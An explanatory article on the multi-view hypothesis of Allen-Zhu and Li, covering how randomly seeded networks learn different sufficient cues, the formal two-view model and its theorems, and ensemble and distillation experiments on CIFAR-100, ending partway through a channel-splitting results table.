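# The multi-view hypothesis: why a neural network can recognise a class from any of several cues

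## What the hypothesis claims

The multi-view hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how neural networks learn to recognise what an image shows. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, windows and headlights, and any one of these is enough to identify it. Some of these cues may be missing, as when a car faces the camera and its wheels are hidden. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, used this example to argue that real datasets commonly contain several sufficient cues for the same class. They also argued that a single network learns only some of these cues in ordinary training, and that which ones it learns depends on chance.

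If the hypothesis is right, two networks with the same test score can recognise cars by different parts and fail on different photographs. This matters for robustness (whether a network keeps working when its inputs change). It also matters for interpretability (the study of what a network computes internally), because a researcher who examines one of these networks is studying only one of several possible ways to recognise cars.

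A cue is any property of an input that helps to predict its class, whether or not the property belongs to the object. A stretch of road, for example, is a cue for "car". A view is a cue that is enough on its own to identify the class, such as a car's wheels. A multi-view example shows all the views of its class, while a single-view example clearly shows only one. A car facing the camera falls between the two, because its headlights and windows are visible but its wheels are not.

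### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class. A neural network does this with layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the class labels on a set of training images.

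A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores $o_1, \ldots, o_q$ over $q$ classes, the probability of class $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{q} \exp(o_k)}.$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with three classes. Scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss measures how bad the prediction was by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

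Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly calculating which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, then moving all the weights a small step that way. An example's influence on the weights depends on how wrong the network still is about it, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score equals the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). For the chicken picture, these differences are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. If the network had already given "chicken" a probability of 0.99, the difference for that class would shrink from −0.31 to −0.01. An example that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no further influence on the weights, and much of the hypothesis depends on this fact.

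The weights must start at random values. If all the units in a layer began with identical weights, they would all compute the same thing and receive the same correction at each step. A layer of 256 units would then always behave like a single unit, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* points out. Programmers draw the random values from a generator that they start with a number called the seed. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the seed usually also fixes the grouping of training images into batches, the random alterations that most training programs make to the images, and random components of the network such as dropout, which switches off some units at each step.

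### The puzzle that prompted it

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. Ensembles have long been one of the most dependable ways to raise accuracy, even when the networks differ only in their random seeds. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained ten speech-recognition networks with the same architecture and procedure but different starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, and the average of the ten reached 61.1%. Giving each network different training data as well made no significant difference.

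They then trained one more network, the same size as the others, to match the ensemble's output probabilities, a method called distillation. The network or ensemble that supplies the probabilities is the teacher, the network that learns to match them is the student, and the teacher's full list of class probabilities for an input is a soft label. A soft label carries more information than a class name. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The student in the speech experiment reached 60.8%, which is more than 80% of the ensemble's gain, and took a tenth of the computation to run. A student can even outperform a single teacher that has the same architecture, and training it this way is called self-distillation.

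Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern in image classifiers, where averaging ten networks raised test accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. They were struck by how little the ten networks seemed to differ. All had the same architecture and training images, and all had reached essentially 100% accuracy on those images. Their test scores were nearly equal too. *Three mysteries in deep learning*, the pair's plain-language account of the work for Microsoft, reports a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points across ten runs of one architecture, so the improvement did not come from compensating for a bad run.

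Averaging can raise accuracy only if the members make different mistakes, so the networks must have learned different things. Existing theories of ensembles mostly covered other situations, in which the members differ in architecture or training data, or in which further training sets the weight given to each member. Distillation adds to the puzzle because the student, a single network of the same size as each member, learns most of what the ensemble has learned. A network's size therefore doesn't seem to explain why it fails to learn all this from the plain labels in the first place.

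In the car example, Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that a network happens to learn to detect wheels early in training. Most of the car photographs show wheels, so the network soon classifies them correctly and with confidence, and from then on they barely affect the weights. The photographs without wheels are too few for the network to learn to detect headlights. It memorises them one by one, perhaps by accidental details of the pixels, and so reaches 100% on the training set while still failing on new cars that face the camera. A network with another seed may learn headlights first, and averaging the two networks' outputs makes it possible to recognise both kinds of photograph. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in a simplified network with artificial data. Experiments have to establish whether it also happens in ordinary networks trained on photographs.

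### Three claims that can fail separately

The explanation combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for all.

The data claim is that classes in real datasets have several views. Whether it is true depends on the images and not on any network trained on them. It can hold to different degrees, since a class could have several views that seldom appear together. In the original paper's thought experiment, 80% of the examples are multi-view. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), which applies the hypothesis to networks trained to withstand deliberately altered images, restates the thought experiment with 60%. Both figures were chosen to make the argument concrete, not measured by counting views in a dataset.

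According to the hypothesis, a single network trained on ordinary labels learns only some of the views. In the simplest version of the theory, each class has two views and a network learns one of them, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that with more views per class, each network would learn a subset. For example, a car classifier that used wheels and windows but ignored headlights would fit the claim.

The seed claim is that networks which differ only in their seed learn different views.

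Suppose a network responds to wheels, windows and headlights, and any one of the three is enough for it to classify an image as a car. This is good evidence for the data claim, because it shows that several cues are each sufficient. But it also counts against the single-network claim, because if one network has learned nearly all the views, an ensemble can add little and a teacher has little to pass on.

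The seed claim can be false even if the other two are true. If wheels were much easier to learn than headlights, every network might learn only wheels. Averaging the networks would then cover no more views than a single network does.

A gain from averaging does not establish the data claim either. One network might rely on the road in the background and another on the colour of the bodywork. Neither cue is enough to identify a car, so neither is a view, but the average of the two networks could easily beat either alone. The gain shows that the networks differ in some useful way, but showing that they have learned different sufficient cues takes other evidence.

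*Convergent Learning* (2015) examined whether networks trained from different seeds learn radically different features that perform equally well, or largely the same ones, by attempting to match the units of one network with those of another. Later results are mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) reports that different starting weights produce only limited diversity, and that the features of one network corresponded closely to those of another even when the two also trained on separately drawn subsets of the data. But Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that the pooled features of several randomly initialised networks were much more useful than those of one large network with more parameters when a linear classifier reused them on data unlike the training data.

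These two results may be compatible, since two networks could agree on most of their features and still differ in a few that matter for unusual images. But the claim about seeds concerns features that would each be enough to identify a class, and neither comparison isolates those features.

### Other uses of the word "view"

The multi-view hypothesis uses "multi-view" differently from most of machine learning. *polyview* (2026), a software package for multi-view learning, uses the standard definition, in which a dataset consists of $M$ tables $\mathbf{X}^{(1)}, \ldots, \mathbf{X}^{(M)}$, each describing the same $N$ objects by a different set of measurements. The tables might hold pictures of the objects from several cameras, or a picture and a caption. Whoever assembles such a dataset knows which measurements belong to which view. In the multi-view hypothesis, the views are all inside one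 ordinary image, and nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. The camera angle affects which views an image shows, but it is not itself a view.

Both meanings are related to co-training, a method from the 1990s that relies on redundant views, each sufficient by itself. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to identify the home pages of university courses among the pages on computer science departments' websites. They described each page in two ways, by the words on it and by the words in the links that point to it, and assumed that either description would be enough to classify the page, given enough labelled examples. Formally, an example is a pair $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and there are two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2)$ is the correct label for every pair that can occur. They trained one classifier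 on each description, starting from only 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the few new pages it was most confident about, and these were added to the training set for both. The two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% after training on the 12 labelled pages alone. The link classifier by itself improved much less, from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. The assumption that either description is enough was evidently only roughly true.

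Blum and Mitchell suggested that co-training would also suit television broadcasts, which combine pictures and sound, or a robot that looks for open doorways with a camera, sonar and a laser. In all these cases a person divides the input into views beforehand and assigns a learner to each, so no view can go unlearned. An image classifier receives all the pixels together and has to find the views itself. Redundancy between views helps in co-training, because each learner can use what it gets from its own view to teach the other. But according to Allen-Zhu and Li, redundancy can keep a lone network from learning more than one view. Once the network has found one, it classifies most of its training images correctly, and the signal from which it could have learned the next view fades.

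## A model with two views per class: why training picks one

Allen-Zhu and Li first illustrate their explanation with a problem that has two classes and four views. $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to one class, $v_3$ and $v_4$ to the other. If the classes are cars and cats, $v_1$ and $v_2$ might be wheels and headlights, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ might be ears and eyes. Each view is a direction in the space of possible inputs, and each input is a weighted sum of these directions plus random noise.

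Eighty percent of the cars show both wheels and headlights at weight 1, 10% show only wheels, and 10% show only headlights. Every car also contains a trace of one of the cat's views at weight 0.1, since a headlight can look slightly like a cat's eye. A typical car is therefore $v_1 + v_2 + 0.1v_4$ plus noise. The cats follow the same pattern, with ears and eyes at weight 1 and a trace of wheels or headlights.

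Training then proceeds as it did for the car photographs, but here the proportions are exact. A network that has learned one view for each class, say wheels and ears, classifies 90% of the training examples correctly. These are all the multi-view examples and the half of the single-view examples that show the view it has learned.

The remaining 10% of training images, cars without wheels and cats without ears, are too few for the network to learn headlights or eyes from, so it memorises them by their noise. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes this phase the same way. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but new images have different noise, so test accuracy is 90%. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, 20% of each class shows only one view and another 20% only the other, so by the same reasoning test accuracy would be 80%.

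The figure of 90% assumes that the network misclassifies every car without wheels. If such a car has a trace of ears, it scores 0 for "car" and 0.1 for "cat", so the network calls it a cat. But if the trace is of eyes, which this network has not learned either, both scores are close to 0 and the network is right about half the time. This exception disappears when there are many classes, because each image then contains traces of several of them and the network has almost certainly learned at least one of those views.

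### The formal model

The theorems concern a larger version of the problem, with $k$ classes and two views per class. Many quantities depend on $k$. The notation $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ means some fixed power of $k$, and $\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ means some fixed power of $\log k$, which grows much more slowly.

An input $X = (x_1, \ldots, x_P)$ is a list of $P = k^2$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. For comparison, cutting a 64 × 64 pixel colour image into 4 × 4 squares gives 256 patches of 48 numbers each. Class $j$ has two views, $v_{j,1}$ and $v_{j,2}$, which are vectors of length 1. All $2k$ views are orthogonal, so a unit whose weights match one view exactly does not respond to any other.

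An example arises in three steps:

1. Choose the correct class $y$ at random, with the same chance for each class.
2. Include both views of class $y$, and add each view of every other class with probability $s/k$. This brings in about $2s$ views of wrong classes on average, where $s$ is at most $k^{0.2}$.
3. Place each included view $v$ in a few patches of its own. Such a patch is $x_p = z_p v + \text{noise}$, where $z_p \geq 0$ is the strength of the view in that patch. All other patches hold only noise.

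The noise consists of random Gaussian values and small amounts of all the views, each at most $\gamma = k^{-1.5}$. The total strength of a view over all its patches depends on whether the example is multi-view or single-view:

| View | Strength in a multi-view example | Strength in a single-view example |
|---|---|---|
| One view of the correct class, chosen at random | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| The other view of the correct class | at least 1 | about $\rho = k^{-0.01}$ |
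| Included views of other classes | at most 0.4 | about $\Gamma = 1/\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ |

Both $\rho$ and $\Gamma$ approach zero as $k$ grows, and $\rho$ eventually becomes much smaller than $\Gamma$. A single-view car image therefore still contains its second view, but more faintly than it contains the views of some other classes.

A share $\mu$ of examples is single-view. Allen-Zhu and Li set $\mu = 1/\mathrm{poly}(k)$ and use $N = k^{1.2}/\mu$ training examples, so a training set contains about $k^{1.2}$ single-view examples. With 100 classes, that is about 250, or two or three per class.

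The network has $m$ units for each class, and the score of class $i$ is

$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \sum_{p=1}^{P} h(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p \rangle),$$

where $w_{i,r}$ is the weight vector of unit $r$ and $h$ is its activation function. Each unit compares its weights with every patch, which makes the network convolutional. The second layer only adds up the responses, so training changes nothing except the vectors $w_{i,r}$. Two units per class, one matched to each view, would be enough to solve the task. The theorems give the network many more, between $\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ and $k$. Its starting weights are random normal values with variance $1/k$. Every step of gradient descent uses the whole training set, so the seed affects the starting weights and not the order of the data.

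The activation function is a smoothed version of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged:

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \leq 0, \\ \dfrac{z^q}{q\varrho^{q-1}} & \text{if } 0 \leq z \leq \varrho, \\ z - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{q}\right)\varrho & \text{if } z \geq \varrho. \end{cases}$$

Here $\varrho = 1/\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ is a small threshold. Above it the function is a straight line, and below it small inputs produce extremely small outputs. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly use $q = 4$, though their result holds for any constant $q \geq 3$.

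The smoothed ReLU lets the network ignore weak noise spread over many patches. With 100 classes there are 10,000 patches, and each may contain a view as noise at strength 0.001. A linear classifier would add these up to as much as 10, far more than the real signal of about 1. But if $\varrho$ is 0.1, the smoothed ReLU turns a response of 0.001 into $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and 10,000 of these add up to only $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that neither a linear classifier nor a polynomial of constant degree can learn the task.

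### How a small head start decides the winner

The same curved section of the activation function also makes the two views of a class compete. The alignment of a unit with a view is the dot product $a = \langle w, v \rangle$, which measures how strongly the unit would respond to that view at strength 1. At the start, all alignments are small and random. When the network trains on an example of class $i$, gradient descent moves each of that class's units in the direction

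$$(1 - \hat{y}_i) \sum_{p} h'(\langle w_{i,r}, x_p \rangle)\, x_p,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class and $h'$ is the slope of the activation function. The factor $1 - \hat{y}_i$ is the fading influence of confidently classified examples. Because of the slope, a patch moves the weights more if the unit already responds to it. With $q = 4$, the slope at a small response $z$ is $(z/\varrho)^3$. A unit that responds twice as strongly to wheels as to headlights therefore moves eight times as fast towards wheels.

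The paper's appendix turns this into a growth rule for $\Lambda_i$, the largest alignment that any unit of class $i$ has with either of the class's views. Early in training,

$$\Lambda_i^{(t+1)} = \Lambda_i^{(t)} + \Theta\!\left(\frac{\eta}{k}\right) h'\!\left(\Lambda_i^{(t)}\right),$$

where $t$ counts the training steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The division by $k$ reflects the fact that only one example in $k$ belongs to the class. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) uses the same growth rule in a theory of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images.

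A simplified illustration shows how much the slope matters. Suppose that the best alignment with each view grows continuously according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = c\,a^3, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{1}{a(t)^2} = \frac{1}{a(0)^2} - 2ct.$$

Suppose the network starts with an alignment of 0.12 for wheels and 0.10 for headlights. For wheels, $1/a^2$ starts at 69.4 and falls to 1 when $2ct = 68.4$. For headlights, $1/a^2$ starts at 100 and has by then fallen to 31.6, which corresponds to an alignment of only 0.18. The lead of wheels over headlights has grown from 20% to more than 450%. The alignment for wheels takes about three quarters of this time to double from 0.12 to 0.24, so it grows slowly at first and much faster near the end.

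The exponent makes a large difference. From the same two starting values, other growth laws give these results:

| Growth rate | Activation function | Headlights when wheels reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| constant | ordinary ReLU | 0.98 |
| proportional to $a$ | $q = 2$ | 0.83 |
| proportional to $a^2$ | $q = 3$ | 0.38 |
| proportional to $a^3$ | $q = 4$ | 0.18 |

A head start alone would only delay the learning of headlights. If $c$ stayed the same, they would also reach 1 after about 45% more training. But $c$ contains the factor $1 - \hat{y}_i$. Once the network can use wheels to give nearly all cars a probability of 0.99, this factor has fallen to 0.01, and headlights grow a hundred times more slowly than before. Training therefore picks one view because of both effects. The head start puts one view far ahead by the time the network begins to classify its examples correctly, and the fading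 gradient then stops the other view from catching up.

Units compete in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li show that, for each class, only units whose starting alignment is close to the largest learn anything useful. There are at most about $\log^5 k$ such units, and the alignments of the others stay near their starting level. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a lottery because the random starting weights decide which units learn. They contrast it with convex optimisation, where training on a regularised problem finds the single best solution whatever the seed.

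The appendix also explains how the network memorises the leftover examples. A car that shows only headlights still contains wheels at the faint strength $\rho$, so the wheel units respond slightly to the patches that contain them. Gradient descent then adds the content of those patches, including their noise, to the units' weights. Only this example contains that noise, so the growth rate has a factor of $\eta/N$ instead of $\eta/k$, and memorisation takes much longer than learning a view. Eventually the wheel units respond strongly to the noise in this image, and the network classifies it as a car. Because the patches have very many dimensions, the noise in one image is almost orthogonal to the noise in any other, so memorising it hardly changes the network's response to other images.

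### The two theorems

Theorem 1 describes a single network. For every sufficiently large $k$ and a small enough step size $\eta$, after $\mathrm{poly}(k)/\eta$ steps of training, the network has the following properties with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(\log^2 k)}$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows:

- It classifies every training example correctly.
- Its error rate on new examples is between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$.

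An approximation from the proof explains the error rate. For nearly all new examples, the score of class $i$ is close to

$$F_i(X) \approx A_{i,1} Z_{i,1}(X) + A_{i,2} Z_{i,2}(X),$$

where $A_{i,\ell}$ is the total positive alignment of the class's units with view $\ell$ and $Z_{i,\ell}(X)$ is the total strength of that view in the input. In a multi-view example, the learned view of the correct class has a strength of at least 1, while views of other classes have at most 0.4, so the correct class wins. A single-view example may show mainly the view that the network has not learned. The learned view then has only the strength $\rho$, some views of other classes have the larger strength $\Gamma$, and one of those classes wins. Half of the single-view examples are of this kind, which gives an error rate of about $\mu/2$.

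This argument holds whichever view the network has learned. If every network learned wheels and none learned headlights, each would still have an error rate of about $\mu/2$. Theorem 1 therefore supports the single-network claim but not the seed claim. It also explains why networks with different seeds have nearly identical test scores, since in this model every network misclassifies about the same number of examples, even if the examples differ.

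The claim about seeds comes from Theorem 2, which concerns the average of $\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ networks that differ only in their starting weights. With the same high probability, this ensemble also classifies every training example correctly, and its error rate on new examples is at most $0.001\mu$. (The paper's introduction gives a looser bound of $0.01\mu$.) This error rate is at least 99.7% lower than a single network's. Two further theorems extend the result to distillation.

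For an ensemble to improve this much, its members must between them learn every view. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in almost every class, one of the two views starts training with an advantage large enough to determine which one the network learns. They also prove that the weaker view has this advantage with probability at least $m^{-O(1)}$, which is one divided by some fixed power of $m$, the number of units per class. Theorem 2 assumes $m = \mathrm{polylog}(k)$, so this probability is at least $1/\mathrm{polylog}(k)$, and $\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ networks are enough to include some that learned the weaker view.

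In the four-feature example, the two views of a class are equally strong, and Allen-Zhu and Li give each a 50% chance of being the one that a network learns. Suppose that an ensemble of $L$ networks classifies an image correctly whenever at least one member knows a view that the image shows. It then gets all multi-view examples right. For a single-view example, the probability that all $L$ members have learned the other view is $2^{-L}$. Since 20% of the examples are single-view, the expected error rate is

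$$20\% \times 2^{-L}.$$

Averaged over many possible ensembles, the error rate is 10% for one network, 5% for two, 2.5% for three and about 0.02% for ten. With two networks, the error rate is 0% if they have learned different views of both classes, which happens a quarter of the time. It is 5% if they have learned different views of only one class, which happens half of the time, and 10% in the remaining quarter, when they have learned the same views of both.

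The assumption that it is enough for one member to recognise a view also holds, at least for small ensembles. If one member out of five recognises headlights, the average score for "car" is a fifth of what it would be if all five did. The trace of a cat's view has a weight of only 0.1, so even if all five members recognise it, the score for "cat" is half the score for "car".

Both theorems assume the data claim. They show that the other two claims follow from the data's structure, but only under the model's assumptions.

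### Which assumptions carry the result

Some of the assumptions only make the proof easier, but the result depends on others, and the explanation may fail if those don't hold in real networks.

**Orthogonal views.** Allen-Zhu and Li write that their work also extends to views that are only nearly orthogonal, so exact orthogonality is a convenience. Strong overlap would change the result. If the directions for wheels and headlights had a dot product of 0.5, a unit that learned wheels would also respond to headlights at half strength. That response would usually outweigh the faint views of other classes, so the network would still recognise cars without wheels.

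Wheels and headlights look different in pixels, but a deep network recognises them from the output of its earlier layers. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the patches in their model can represent such an output. The assumption that the views are orthogonal is then an assumption about what the earlier layers compute, and in a real network those layers are still changing while the network learns one view over the other.

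The model is a two-layer network with a smoothed activation function. The competition between views depends on faster-than-proportional growth, which comes from that activation function. With ordinary ReLUs, both views would grow at nearly the same rate, as the table of growth laws shows, and the network would learn wheels and headlights together. Most image classifiers use ordinary ReLUs or something close to them, so the theorem's mechanism does not carry over directly to those classifiers.

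Depth could have a similar effect, because a response in a deep network depends on a product of weights from successive layers. As a simplification, suppose a response is $u = w^n$, the product of $n$ equal weights. Each weight then grows in proportion to $w^{n-1}$, and the response in proportion to $u^{2-2/n}$. If wheels again start at 0.12 and headlights at 0.10, then by the time wheels reach 1, headlights reach 0.70 with three layers or 0.46 with ten. Deep networks with ordinary ReLUs can therefore have a head-start effect, but this calculation suggests that it is weaker than in the theorem. They might learn one view well and the other partly.

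**Few single-view examples.** The leftover cars all show headlights, so together they push the network towards learning headlights, while each of them separately pushes it towards memorising noise. The network memorises them instead of learning headlights only if there are few of them. The proof allows at most $(k^2/s)\rho^{q-1}$ single-view examples in the training set. Under this limit and the other bounds in the appendix, these examples can increase the network's alignment with the losing view by only about $1/s$ of its starting value, ignoring logarithmic factors, before the network has memorised them all. With many more such examples, the alignment could grow until the network learned the view.

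In the four-feature example, 20% of the examples are single-view, whereas in the theorems $\mu$ shrinks towards zero as the number of classes grows. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If 10% of the images in a class lacked the view that a network had learned, it would have 50 images from which to learn another. The theorems don't show whether that is too few. The single-network claim is therefore most plausible for views that are seldom the only one visible, and failing to learn such a view also reduces accuracy the least.

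The theorems hold when the number of classes $k$ is "sufficiently large", and with the values in the main text, no dataset has enough classes. With 100 classes, $\rho = k^{-0.01}$ is about 0.95, so the view that should be nearly missing from a single-view example has almost its full strength. The network gets such examples wrong only if $\rho$ is smaller than $\Gamma$. Even if $\Gamma$ were as large as $1/\ln k$, this would require about $10^{281}$ classes. The appendix allows $\rho = k^{-0.2}$, which lowers the number to about 330,000.

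The theorems as stated also don't cover the four-feature example, because it has only two classes. Allen-Zhu and Li note that they could adapt the proof to a fixed number of classes by giving each class more views.

These numbers limit what the theorems cover, but they are only weak evidence against the explanation. A photo of a car from the front hides its wheels however many other classes there are. The proof uses the large $k$ mainly to treat many small quantities as negligible, and neither the head start nor the fading gradient requires a large $k$.

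**Views of similar strength.** This assumption matters most for the seed claim. The theorems do allow one view to be consistently stronger than the other, and the appendix states how large a head start the weaker one then needs. Let $S_\ell$ be the average of $\sum_p z_p^q$ for view $\ell$ over the multi-view training examples, counting only those of the class in question, and let $\Lambda_\ell^{(0)}$ be the best starting alignment with that view. Apart from a small safety margin, view 2 wins if

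$$\Lambda_2^{(0)} > \Lambda_1^{(0)} \left(\frac{S_1}{S_2}\right)^{\frac{1}{q-2}}.$$

The exponent explains why the proof needs $q$ to be greater than 2. At $q = 2$ both alignments grow exponentially, and the stronger view eventually overtakes the weaker one whatever the starting weights. For $q = 4$ the exponent is $1/2$. Suppose each view occupies one patch at a constant strength. If wheels are 1.2 times as strong as headlights, then $S_1/S_2 = 1.2^4 \approx 2.07$, and headlights need a starting alignment 1.44 times as large for training to pick them. If wheels are twice as strong, headlights need a starting alignment four times as large.

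Leads of this size are rare. With 100 units per class, each view's best starting alignment is the largest of 100 random values, and two such maxima seldom differ much. In a rough calculation with independent normal values, headlights have about a 6% chance of winning when wheels are 1.2 times as strong, and far below a one-in-a-million chance when wheels are twice as strong. The weaker view's chance also falls as the number of units grows, which is why Theorem 2 assumes a small $m$.

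Allen-Zhu and Li contrast their symmetrical features with an earlier study of learning rates. In that study, one of the two features was easy to memorise and the other generalised to new data. The learning rate, not the seed, determined which one a network learned.

Theorem 2 holds even when the views are somewhat unequal in strength, because the number of networks in it grows with $k$, but practical ensembles often have five or ten members. If each class in the four-feature example had one view with a 94% chance of being learned and another with a 6% chance, the expected error rate of ten networks would be $10\% \times (0.94^{10} + 0.06^{10})$, or about 5.4%, compared with 0.02% for equally strong views. If the strengths were even more unequal, nearly every network would learn the same view of each class, and averaging the networks would leave the error rate at 10%.

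## Ensembles of image classifiers and language models

Ensembles offer a first test of whether networks trained on real data learn different views, because averaging helps only if the members differ. Allen-Zhu and Li ran such experiments on photographs in 2020, and others have since repeated some of them with language models.

### Ten networks on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ResNets (residual networks), a standard family of image classifiers in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Ten 34-layer ResNets, trained separately, classified an average of 71.66% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.85%. Allen-Zhu and Li also combined the outputs of ten untrained networks and trained them together as one large network. Its accuracy was 68.88%, lower than the average for a single ResNet-34.

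They repeated the comparison with other architectures. In the names below, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width relative to the basic design.

| Architecture | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Combined network trained as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 72.99% |
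| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four networks) |

For ResNet-34, the ensemble lowers the error rate from 28.34% to 23.15%, removing about 18% of a single network's errors. Across all six architectures, the share is between 16% and 20%. In the four-feature example, ten networks remove more than 99% of the errors. Averaging ten networks should correct most errors caused by missing views of similar strength, so such errors can make up at most about a fifth of a single network's errors on CIFAR-100. Some of the others may come from views that all ten networks missed, which an ensemble cannot reveal. Many probably have nothing to do with views, because the photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels and some classes, such as oaks and maples, are hard to tell apart at that size.

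The combined network has as many parameters as the ensemble, so parameter count alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. Under the multi-view hypothesis, the advantage comes from a difference in when the gradient shrinks. Ten networks trained separately each have their own loss, so each keeps learning until it classifies the training images correctly by itself. The ten parts of the combined network share one output and one loss. Once a few parts detect wheels well enough for the whole network to recognise most cars, the gradient shrinks for every part, including any that had begun to learn headlights. The combined network behaves like a single network with ten times as many units and learns one view per class.

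By this argument, the combined network should do about as well as a single network. But it did three to four points worse for the narrower architectures and slightly better for the widest ones, where memory limits allowed only four to six networks to be combined. The theory does not explain the shortfall. One possible cause is that Allen-Zhu and Li trained the combined network with the same procedure as a single one. Each part contributes a tenth of the output, so its gradient is about a tenth as large, and the usual training settings may not suit gradients that small.

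### When the features cannot change

According to an older account, an ensemble helps because it has more features to choose from. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this account with models whose features stay fixed. A neural tangent kernel (NTK) model replaces a network with its linear approximation around the random starting weights. If the starting weights are $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and training changes each $w_i$ by $\delta_i$, the approximation for an input $x$ is

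$$f_{w+\delta}(x) \approx f_w(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_i}.$$

The derivatives form a long list of features of the input. The starting weights completely determine these features, and training changes only how much each one contributes.

The best of ten NTK models built from a ten-layer convolutional network reached 64.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Averaging the ten models reached 67.38%, and training their sum as a single model reached 69.37%. The corresponding figures for a different NTK model on CIFAR-100 were 31.90%, 38.32% and 41.47%. With fixed features, training the sum is better than averaging, the opposite of the result for ResNets. Ten NTK models have ten times as many features as one, and training them together finds a better combination of those features than averaging ten combinations found separately.

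Distillation barely improved the NTK models, because a student with its own fixed features cannot acquire the teacher's, but it allowed a single ResNet to recover part of the ensemble's gain. A ResNet can therefore represent much of what the ensemble has learned, even though ordinary training does not learn it. This is consistent with the single-network claim but does not show that the missing features are views.

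In a further control experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li generated ten-class datasets of random vectors, drawn from a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, and labelled them using small networks unknown to the learner. These inputs have no parts, like a car's wheels or headlights, that would each be enough to identify the class. The researchers chose the number of dimensions so that a single network would usually score between 60% and 80%, which left room for improvement. They then trained ten networks of each of several types on each dataset.

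The ensembles barely helped. In one typical case, the best single network scored 80.3% and the best ensemble 79.6%. In another, with a clear margin between the classes, they scored 92.1% and 91.7%. Flipping 10% of the labels at random made little difference, although averaging is supposed to be most useful when labels are noisy.

This comparison slightly understates the benefit of ensembling, because it compares the ensembles with the best of ten networks, while the ResNet results use the mean. Scores on the Gaussian data had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and the best of ten normally distributed scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. An ensemble that only equals the best network therefore beats a typical one by roughly a point, which is still much less than the five points on CIFAR-100.

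Different seeds are thus not enough to make an ensemble useful, and the structure of the data also matters. But photographs differ from Gaussian vectors in almost every respect, so the control does not show that redundant views are the cause.

### Heatmaps and missing channels

For more direct evidence of views, Allen-Zhu and Li compared heatmaps from ten ResNet-34s and their ensemble for several car photographs. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. For the same car, different networks' heatmaps were strongest on different parts.

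The heatmaps are the paper's most direct illustration of the multi-view hypothesis, but they cover only a few images. A bright mark on a wheel means that the wheel influenced the output, but it does not establish that the network could have recognised the car from the wheel alone, or that it fails on cars whose wheels are hidden. Networks could also produce visibly different heatmaps by weighing the same parts slightly differently.

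The channel-splitting test provides numbers. A layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, each a grid of responses to one learned pattern across the whole image. Allen-Zhu and Li took a trained ResNet, kept its early layers fixed, and trained new later layers on their output. In version (a) the fixed part is the first of the ResNet's three blocks, and in version (b) it is the first two. They then reduced the number of channels that the new layers received, either by giving each of eight networks a different eighth of the channels or by replacing every eight channels with their average. These are the results for ResNet-28-2, with eight networks in each ensemble:

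| Input to the new layers | (a) Single | (a) Ensemble | (b) Single | (b) Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels | 76.09% | 80.33% | 76.12% | 79.63% |
| A different eighth for each network | 70.84% | 78.75% | 69.21% | 78.20% |
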